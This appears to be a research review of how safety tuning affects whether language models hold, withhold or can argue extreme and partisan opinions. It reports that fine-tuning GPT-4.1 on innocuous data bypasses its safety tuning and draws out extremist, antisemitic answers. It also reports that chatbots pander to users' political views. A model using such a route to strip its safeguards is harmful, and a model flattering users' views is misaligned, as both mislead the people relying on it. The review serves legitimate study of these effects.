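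Asking about an average citizen brought the models' answers closer to the national average but did not recover the range of opinion within a country. The answers became less varied, and the distance between the models' distributions and people's rose from 0.435 to 0.451. If 10% of a country's people hold an extreme view, this change in the prompt could elicit the majority's opinion and still leave out the extreme one.

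GPT-5 refused the sensitive questions slightly less often than the benign ones, and it had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions of any model in the study. Tuning therefore does not have to cause frequent refusals.

### How much the refusal readings can show

With only 29 sensitive questions, a few unusual ones could have produced the gap. To check their selection, Zahraei and colleagues had three language models rate all 864 questions for sensitivity, which gave a set of 222 that included the original 29. On this set, withheld answers were on average as accurate as stated ones. The full distributions of withheld answers were still somewhat closer to people's than those of stated answers, but the difference was less than half as large as on the original questions.

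The researchers explain this by saying that suppression affects only the few subjects that safety tuning targets directly. That is plausible, but the gap would also disappear on a wider set if it had appeared on the narrow set by chance. Either way, the finding does not support the idea that tuned models have more accurate opinions hidden behind refusals on controversial subjects in general.

Answers mislabeled as refusals don't seem to explain the gap. Human reviewers found that 136 of 500 supposed refusals contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. Removing replies that a validated filter flagged as probable answers slightly widened the gap, from 0.025 to 0.030.

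The probabilities are less reliable. When Zahraei and colleagues reversed the order of the answer labels in the one model they tested, a question's score changed by an average of 0.147, about six times the gap they were trying to measure. The changes went in both directions, so they should partly cancel out over many questions, but there were only 29. The researchers therefore make no claims about individual questions.

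Other research also gives reason for caution about first-token probabilities. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that they often disagree with what a tuned model then writes, especially on sensitive subjects where it is likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that first-token answers were less accurate the more often they disagreed with the written ones. In the study of refusals, the most probable number matched the written answer 92.5% of the time. This is reassuring, but the researchers could check the match only where the model had answered, and they needed the method for cases where it hadn't.

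It is also unclear how specific the withheld knowledge is. If a model that refuses to answer has accurate knowledge of Libyan opinion, that knowledge should match opinion in Libya better than opinion in other countries. For most models, it matched Libya no better or only slightly better. A rough idea of opinion across the region could produce much of the result.

When Zahraei and colleagues altered internal signals associated with refusal, models answered questions they had previously refused, which is evidence that those signals help cause the refusals. The researchers also found signs that tuning had partly counteracted the information itself, and they think tuning probably both blocks information and erases some of it.

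For extreme opinions, the most important limit is that the questions tested the model's knowledge of what people believe. A model that correctly says most Libyans strongly disapprove of homosexuality is reporting a fact about Libya, and it may have no tendency to express disapproval when nobody has mentioned Libya, with or without safety tuning.

### Partisan signals in Llama 3.1

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on material closer to the models' own political opinions. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday subjects, such as "Medicare for All would", and examined the models' internal activity as well as the text they produced.

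Tam measured partisanship with a simple classifier trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The classifier used the tuned model's internal activity as it processed each tweet to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. A positive score means the activity resembles that for Republican tweets, and a negative score means it resembles that for Democratic tweets. Given one tweet from each party, the classifier would score the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time.

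| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The text changed in the same way. The base model generated text that called Medicare for All a disaster and abortion access a right, and it continued a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union as if the organisation were writing. The tuned model described each policy or listed arguments for and against it. Both models gave similar advice on how to cook a steak.

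Tam also used software to break the internal activity down into thousands of recurring patterns, and identified five that corresponded to political messages, such as attacks on President Biden. Some of the five appeared occasionally in the base model, but none appeared in the tuned model on any of the 84 prompts. When Tam strengthened two of the patterns, the base model's writing shifted towards the matching political side, while the tuned model's stayed balanced.

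Tam thinks tuning left the model's partisan structure in place but disconnected it from what the model writes. The classifier's accuracy supports part of this, since a model that could no longer tell the parties apart could not have produced such distinct activity for their tweets. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the tuned model's activity along the whole partisan direction changed its text, though sometimes towards the wrong party. The tuned model can therefore still recognise partisan language and, under artificial conditions, produce it.

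Comparing the two models' score ranges is less informative than it looks. Tam warns that the base model's scores cannot be read as degrees of partisanship, because the classifier learned only from the tuned model. The scores also depend on style. Nearly all of the tuned model's scores were slightly Republican although its text was neutral, partly because it writes in a formal, list-like style that was more common in the Republican tweets. If the tuned model received its prompts in a chat template, the identical wording at the end of each prompt could have narrowed its range further.

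The inactivity of the five patterns is also ambiguous, because they were rare even in the base model and one of them appeared on prompts about breakfast and buying a car. Adding a fixed amount of a pattern changes the partisan score by the same number in any model, whether or not the model uses that pattern. This arithmetic explains why strengthening a pattern moved the score equally in both models, a result Tam takes to mean that the tuned model's internal representation still responds.

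The study also tested only one small model from 2024, which Meta tuned with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Tam does not claim that other models work the same way. The study concerned partisan opinions, most of which are not extreme. Its clearest finding about opinions comes from the text the models generated, in which the base model readily took sides and the tuned model did not. This is consistent with tuning suppressing opinions that remain in the model, but tuning could also have narrowed every kind of answer and left balanced summaries as the only common response.

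### Stereotypes that disappear from open statements

*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier research on racial bias, which found that tuning reduces openly stated stereotypes but leaves the underlying associations intact. If tuning affects opinions the same way, a model that never endorses an extreme view might still be influenced by it in tasks that don't directly ask for its opinion.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that tuning cut the agreement of Llama 3 models with explicit racial stereotypes to almost 0% but increased bias in tests of indirect association. The tuned models often did not represent race internally. The researchers suggest that this made the bias worse, because a model that does not represent race cannot correct for it. Tuning therefore changed the models' internal representations as well as their statements, rather than hiding an unchanged view.

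Tuning does not reliably hide stereotypes either. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models judge tweets written in standard American English and in African American English. Bias was generally at least as large when the dialect was named as when the models had to infer it. If tuning mainly suppressed open prejudice, naming the dialect should have reduced the bias. Stereotypes differ from political opinions, but these conflicting results are a reason not to assume that views a model stops expressing remain unchanged inside it.

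### Extreme answers after lessons about music

The strongest evidence that tuned models retain extreme views comes from training them further on text that contains no such views. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. One set gave academic answers to economics questions from a free-market perspective. Another expressed musical tastes associated with American conservatives, such as preferring country music to hip-hop. Most of the sets were factually defensible, and all passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

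The researchers then tested the models with 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing answers and 85 designed to draw out extreme left-wing ones. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Extra training | Examples | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
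| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Conservative musical tastes | 100 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Progressive musical tastes | 100 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Accurate food-safety advice | 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The model with conservative musical tastes made false claims about Jewish power in politics. The one with progressive tastes called a landlord who lives off inherited property "mostly a parasite". When asked only for its opinion of Black people, the model trained on right-leaning economics blamed racial inequality mainly on differences in skills and preferences.

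The judge measured how firmly each reply resisted extreme content, and gave 0.4 to 0.6 to a neutral reply or a refusal without an explanation. Some of the rise from 0.09 to 0.28 could therefore come from the model pushing back less, without endorsing anything. Weaker pushback alone cannot fully explain the score of 0.65, because a model that refused every prompt without explanation would score at most 0.6.

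The balanced economics set is another reason for caution, because it raised the score on the right-wing prompts as much as the right-leaning set did. In a later run with five replies per prompt, the results differed, at 0.29 for the balanced set and 0.40 for the right-leaning set. Even so, part of the effect seems to come from fine-tuning on economics written in an academic style, whatever its politics.

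Tests that didn't use a language model as a judge also found large shifts. Graham and colleagues gave the models a German voting-advice quiz with 38 policy statements. After a model was trained on conservative musical tastes, its agreement with the AfD, the most right-wing party in the German parliament, rose from 24% to 89%, and its agreement with the Greens fell from 86% to 18%. The training examples mentioned no parties or policies.

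The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the effect depended on hidden traits of Claude, which had written most of the examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on 147 explanations published by right-leaning think tanks and 92 published by left-leaning ones. The share of highly extreme replies rose from 0.4% to 24.7% with the right-leaning text and to 5.1% with the left-leaning text. Both sets were openly political, so the result is less surprising than the one for music.

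### Why the examples cannot have taught the views

A hundred short answers about songs contain no information about immigration, race or German politics. The two models with conservative and progressive tastes trained on a total of 38,804 tokens, apparently counting each of the four passes through the data. Each model's dataset is therefore roughly 4,900 tokens, or a few pages of text. A model cannot learn a whole ideology from that, so the content of its extreme answers must have come from earlier training.

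The speed of the change supports this. Four passes through 100 examples, at one example per update, make 400 updates, whereas models trained without certain facts about biology had not fully relearned them after 10,000. The new training also did not damage the model in general, as its score on school mathematics problems went from 94.6% to 95.5%.

Fine-tuning on any data might also weaken safety tuning and let extreme answers through. The balanced economics set suggests that this may explain some of the effect. But accurate food-safety advice raised the scores only to 0.15, and 150 examples praising popular music lowered the right-wing score to 0.04. The direction in which the answers moved also depended largely on the politics associated with the examples, which a general loss of caution would not explain.

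The size of the effect varies between models. When Graham and colleagues repeated the economics experiment on Google's Gemma 3 12B, its opinions on ten unrelated subjects moved 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with nearly 0.2 each way for GPT-4.1. Balanced economics examples moved Gemma further right than right-leaning ones did. Mixing the examples with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers also weakened the effect, particularly on the right.

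### Remembered opinions or newly composed ones

These results show that GPT-4.1 contained information about the extreme views, but they don't show that it tended to endorse them before the extra training. It might have composed them from general knowledge. A model with information about who tends to like country music, and what the most conservative of those people are said to believe, could infer what kind of person it was imitating and supply that person's other views. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers an identity from the examples and applies it to other subjects.

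One of their stranger results supports this account. After training on right-leaning economics, the model chose the right-hand option more often in questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. Its share of "right" answers, including clockwise and starboard, rose from 47% to 54%, while training on left-leaning economics lowered it to 42%. The training seems to have strengthened everything associated with the word "right", including meanings unrelated to politics. The model is unlikely to have already had a hidden preference for turning right.

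If the model only had to compose these opinions, examples in the prompt should work about as well as fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues put five training examples in GPT-4.1's prompt and told it to apply the same perspective to every topic. Left-leaning economics examples moved its opinions on the ten unrelated subjects by about 0.15 on average, close to the 0.2 from fine-tuning. Right-leaning economics examples moved them by only about 0.01, although fine-tuning again moved them by 0.2.

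The left-wing result fits composition well. The right-wing result shows that fine-tuning did something a prompt could not, but there are at least two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have released ready-made right-wing opinions that safety tuning was holding back. Or the model may have been able to compose such opinions from general knowledge all along, but safety tuning blocked it from doing so until the new examples weakened that tuning.

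The details in the extreme answers suggest that the model drew at least some of their content from its training data. When the researchers asked one model about a discredited theory of racial differences, it described the theory's predictions and presented them as confirmed. Its training data must have covered the theory, but perhaps only through the work of critics, so the details do not show that the model had learned to endorse those predictions.

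Under either explanation, GPT-4.1 could still express extreme opinions, however scarce they were in its training data. Other models may have lost more of this ability, since some tuned models no longer recognise which answer fits a viewpoint.

Researchers need to know how the base model would have responded to the same prompts to tell a suppressed tendency from a newly created one. Graham and colleagues could not test this with GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not released its base model. Google has released the base version of Gemma 3, so they could give it the 170 prompts as a conversation and count how often it endorsed extreme views. If it did so often and the tuned version rarely did, tuning had removed an existing tendency. If the base model also rarely did so, the tendency probably came from the new examples, and the base model had only the knowledge.

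## Whether models can argue extreme positions when asked

A chatbot that never volunteers an extreme opinion may still argue for one when a user asks. If it doesn't, it may be unable to, or it may refuse despite being able to, and these problems need different fixes. Recent models rarely refuse to take an extreme position when they only have to choose an answer from a list, but it is less certain how well they can argue for one in their own words. One experiment shows that tuning can make a model unable to follow a viewpoint, and that researchers can easily mistake this inability for a gap in the training data.

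### Essays from eight extreme personas

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, tested how extreme a position models would argue. They used the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (authoritarian to liberal). They told 27 models to adopt each of eight extreme personas, such as a left-wing authoritarian, and write a short essay on every statement. They also tested the models without a persona. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated more than 17,000 essays from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and these ratings determined each model's position on the compass for each persona.

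The area covered by these positions is the model's "Overton window", a term from political theory for the range of views that a society finds acceptable. The windows ranged from under 1% to 67% of the compass, and eight models covered more than half of it. Each scale runs from −10 to 10, so a square window around the centre would cover 1% of the compass if it reached 1 point in each direction, 25% if it reached 5 points, and 67% if it reached 8.2 points.

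| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1: 0.3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 51.4% |
| Meta | Llama 2 7B: 1.7% | Llama 4 Scout: 50.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 23.6% | GPT-5 mini: 62.5% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 29.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 67.5% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V2: 5.6% | DeepSeek R1: 1.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 32B: 51.8% | Qwen 3: 21.4% |

Later models could often argue a wider range of positions, though not at every company. Most models could reach the far left-liberal corner, and most also leaned in that direction by default. Few reached the authoritarian extremes or the corner that combines free markets with social liberalism. Safety rules might explain why few models reached the authoritarian extremes, but there is no obvious safety reason to block an essay in favour of low taxes and personal freedom.

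A model's window can be small because the model refused to answer, wrote essays that balanced both sides, or wrote clumsy essays that argued the wrong side. The size of the window does not show which of these happened, so Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe the models as "unwilling or unable" to argue for positions outside it. They also note that their method does not measure the quality of the arguments or identify the statements on which a model held back.

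The AI rater, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is another weakness. It agreed with human judgements on 90.3% of 248 test essays, but only on a two-way choice. The check did not test the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree", which a position near the edge of the compass depends on. The rater was also an old model by 2025, and it rated its own essays along with the others.

Some of the positions may only show where the scoring puts a model that takes no side. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same default position, 0.4 on the economic scale and 2.4 on the social one, which would be unlikely if both had taken sides on the 62 statements. The most restricted DeepSeek models were also near the economic centre and slightly authoritarian, which may reflect neutral essays or refusals rather than authoritarian views.

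### What differences between developers suggest

Some models' windows are more than fifty times as large as others', which suggests that scarce training data isn't the main reason for the gaps. Large web corpora have similar political content, so scarce data should give models from different companies similar windows. Tuning varies more from company to company, so it is a plausible cause. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept all its pro-Chinese-government positions when the researchers varied the language of the prompt and the arguments in it, which looks deliberate.

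Models in that study also often kept their positions when prompted with arguments or translations. Across 24 issues and nine models, the model's position stayed the same in 118 of 216 cases. But these prompts didn't include instructions to adopt a different view, so a model that keeps its position may still be able to argue for the other side.

Differences between developers do not prove that tuning is responsible, because the models also differ in size and skill. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen covered 12.2% of the compass, while the 32-billion-parameter version covered 51.8%. A larger model may be better at working out what a right-wing authoritarian would write about a statement on art or astrology. Llama's window also grew as Meta moved from a 7-billion-parameter model to much larger ones. Undisclosed differences in training data could matter too.

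### Newer models on multiple-choice questions

A test of newer models found much smaller differences between companies. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, to respond to 70 political statements by choosing one of five answers. The system prompt described one of 12 personas in 70 to 250 words. The personas covered four political directions, each at three degrees of intensity from moderate to radical. The persona explained 88% of the variation in the answers on the economic scale and 93% on the social scale, while the choice of model explained less than 3% on either.

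Refusals stayed at about 1% even when the prompt explicitly allowed them, and neutral answers almost disappeared under the extreme personas. Recent models will therefore select extreme answers in a role, but this is much easier than writing an essay. The radical left persona described all wealth as structural theft, which nearly determines the answer to a question about taxing the rich. Bućan and colleagues also chose personas that would spread answers across the scale, so the large effect of the persona partly results from the test's design. The small effect of the model is more informative, since a model that resisted extreme roles would have stood out.

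Bućan and colleagues also explain why researchers disagree about which extremes models resist. Earlier work by Bernardelle and colleagues found that models responded more strongly to right-wing authoritarian personas than to left-wing libertarian ones, which seems to contradict the gaps in the essay study. The two findings can both be true because a model that starts on the left has further to move to reach the right. Suppose a model starts at −5 on a scale from −10 to 10, then moves to −9 when told to be radically left-wing and to 6 when told to be radically right-wing. It moves 11 points right and only 4 left, yet it ends 4 points short of the right-hand extreme and 1 point short of the left-hand one.

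### How tuning can remove a viewpoint

Dierking and colleagues directly tested whether tuning can make a model unable to take a viewpoint. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible, which depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. For each dimension, they trained one copy of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) towards one end and a second copy towards the other. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

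The researchers measured default answers, steerability and recognition at each stage of training. To test steerability, they described one side of a question as a principle and told the model to follow it "without exception". To test recognition, they described the same principle but asked only which answer fitted it. They counted a question as steerable or recognised only if the model chose the right answer for both sides. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 on questions it had not trained on.

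| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The first 50% comes from averaging runs that trained towards opposite sides.)

After one-sided training, the model gave the trained answer almost every time, whichever side the prompt told it to take. The prompt had just as little effect on questions about work and family, which were not in the training examples.

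Unwillingness explained only a small share of these steering failures. Most were due to inability, since the model also failed to recognise the answer on those questions.

The last column of the table gives the results after the researchers trained the model further on recognition questions alone. None of these questions told the model to adopt a viewpoint, yet it regained the ability to do so after a few updates, while its default answers mostly stayed on the trained side. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so training on one may have directly helped with the other. Dierking and colleagues therefore do not claim that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability.

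The original Llama model also followed both instructions more often than it recognised both answers, so it could follow a viewpoint without passing the recognition test. The two abilities are strongly but not perfectly linked in this experiment.

### An inability that looks like missing data

Tuning can produce the same failure that the scarcity explanation predicts. The one-sided Llama model fails to identify which answer an individualist would give, although it could do so before the one-sided training, and its pretraining data had not changed. Someone who tested only the tuned model would probably conclude that it had never learned what individualism involves and blame the pretraining data.

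The quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. By contrast, the models trained without certain biology texts relearned slowly. If a chatbot lacks an extreme viewpoint for the same reason as in the Llama experiment, a little recognition training might restore it without new pretraining data.

The loss appeared smaller in written answers, which were scored on a seven-point scale where 7 fully matches the requested side and 4 is neutral. When the prompt asked for the side opposite to the training, Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 4.89 after 1,314 updates. By then it followed both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate the loss, since a model that fails nearly all the questions can still lean toward the requested side when it writes its own answer.

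A model can give one-sided answers by default without losing the ability to argue other positions. After GPT-4.1 mini was tuned with DPO, its default answers were almost entirely one-sided at every strength of training. At β = 0.5, it still passed the steering and recognition tests on more than 80% of questions, but at β = 20, both pass rates fell below 25%. A chatbot's default answers are therefore a poor guide to whether it could argue for an extreme opinion.

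Disagreement among raters did little to prevent a one-sided default. The researchers also trained Llama with reward models, flipping some of the preferences to imitate a divided population. At the strongest setting, a population split 75% to 25% produced a default about as one-sided as a unanimous population did (93% and 92%). With a 55% to 45% split, the figure was 70%.

### Very liberal and very conservative answers

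The cultural questions are far from extreme politics, but Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with 719 political questions from Pew surveys. They chose questions on which about two-thirds or more of very liberal Democrats took one side and a similar share of very conservative Republicans took the other. Before any further training, the model gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time. It followed instructions for both groups on 46% of the questions and recognised both groups' answers on only 13%.

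A model guessing at random would recognise both answers about 25% of the time, so 13% suggests that the model often chose the same answer whichever group the prompt named. The developer had already tuned this starting model, so its weak recognition could come from that tuning, from the pretraining data, or from confusion about the task.

One-sided training had a smaller effect here and did not follow the earlier pattern. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. This is evidence against the simple explanation that tuning reduces steerability by removing recognition. Training on recognition questions still raised both, recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%.

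The researchers merged answers such as "favour" and "strongly favour" into one side, so the test measured whether the model could take a group's side, not whether it could go to the far end of a scale. They also trained the model towards a single viewpoint, whereas commercial tuning combines many aims. The experiments establish that tuning can make a model unable to express a viewpoint, but not how often it has done so in the chatbots people use.

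### Chatbots that move towards the user

Users can also steer a chatbot without instructing it. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used a DeepSeek model to play users talking to ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. Each simulated user had one of five political identities, from extreme left to extreme right, and one of three tones. The simulated users argued for their views without naming their ideology and ended each conversation with a code word indicating whether they had convinced the chatbot.

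*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and that the effect was strongest with the extreme personas. This suggests that tuned models will support some radical positions that they don't volunteer. La Banca (2026) reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil found something similar: models that knew a user's political views tended to mirror them.

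The extreme personas were milder than their names suggest. The extreme right-wing persona believed that immigration mainly benefits corporations and elites and weakens national identity, but did not call for ending it. On vaccines, the same persona believed people have a right to question official medical claims, a view a chatbot can accept without opposing vaccination. GPT-4o often confused the extreme conservatives with the mainstream ones when it read the personas' opening statements.

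The chatbots also gave way much less on questions of fact. When the researchers asked after the conversations whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whoever it had been talking to. It was less firm about whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 election, flatly denying this in 60–70% of conversations with extreme conservatives, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals.

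Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. In 7,674 real conversations, ChatGPT tended to copy the user's partisan vocabulary, such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker", though this is weaker evidence than agreeing with the user would be. On a scale from −1 (only liberal terms) to 1 (only conservative terms), when one user scored 1 point higher than another, ChatGPT's replies to that user tended to score about 0.3 points higher.

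These results can be true even if chatbots pull hardliners towards the centre, as Burn-Murdoch reported in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Suppose a chatbot usually answers 3 on a five-point scale, but answers 4 when it talks to a user at 5. It has pandered by a full point, but its answer is still more moderate than the user's.

A chatbot's pandering is only weak evidence that it can argue extreme positions. The user supplies the arguments, so the chatbot can agree without making a case of its own. It may also endorse the user's complaint about elites without endorsing the radical policy that the complaint might support.

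### What a fair test needs

To find out whether a model is unable or unwilling to argue an extreme position, researchers have to measure separately whether it recognizes the position, whether it will argue for it, and how well it does so. To test recognition, they could show the model several arguments about immigration and ask which one a person who wants to end immigration would make. The options should include an argument for reducing immigration, because a model may be able to distinguish the two sides of the debate but not a moderate position from an extreme one.

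Willingness, the share of requests on which a model argues the position, varies greatly by subject and company. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Claude refused to give a position on abortion 92% of the time and GPT 7%, while neither refused on climate change. A model that refuses may still lean towards one position.

Averaging refusals with real answers hides this difference. The same audit measured how strongly each assistant's position depended on the user's political identity. For DeepSeek on abortion, the figure was 1.53 when the researchers used only real answers and 0.36 when they gave every refusal a score of 5. On the second measure, a model that seldom answers but adapts readily when it does would look like one that barely adapts.

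The length of the instruction also matters. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compares short ideological labels with detailed descriptions of a persona's principles to see whether models respond only to keywords. A detailed description supplies much of the content, so following it mainly shows that the model will argue the position when asked. A label such as "authoritarian left" leaves the model to fill in the beliefs, so it is a better test of what the model learned in training.

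Quality is the hardest of the three to measure, because a model can comply and still do a poor job. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models played fictional characters less convincingly the less moral the characters were. When asked to be manipulative, they often became crudely aggressive instead. The researchers suspect safety tuning is the reason, though villains may also be harder to write. An essay for an extreme position could fail in the same way, expressing anger instead of the reasons the position's real supporters give.

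Persuasiveness is one possible measure of how well a model argues. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), some participants talked to a model with hidden instructions to respond as, for example, a "radical left U.S. Democrat". PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* reports that such conversations could change people's views. But one task used obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, so that participants would have few firm opinions to defend. An argument can also persuade people because the model has softened it.

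People who hold an extreme position would be better judges of whether a model argues for it faithfully. Researchers could mix a model's essays for ending immigration, for example, with essays by real supporters, hide who wrote them, and ask other supporters which ones make their case faithfully. They should also have the model argue for a moderate position and for an unusual but harmless one, such as a three-storey limit on buildings. If the essay on building heights is just as weak as the one on ending immigration, the model is probably bad at arguing for unfamiliar views in general.

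| Recognises the position | Response to the request | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Refuses | Unwilling |
| Yes | Argues it well | Able and willing, whatever its default answer |
| Yes | Argues it weakly, but argues harmless unusual views well | Tuning may be softening the argument |
| No | Argues it weakly or takes the wrong side | Unable, because of either tuning or missing data |

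The last row needs a further test. If the base model recognises the position, tuning probably caused the loss. If the base model also fails, researchers could briefly train the tuned model on recognition questions about other issues, to avoid teaching it this position, and then check whether it recognises the position.
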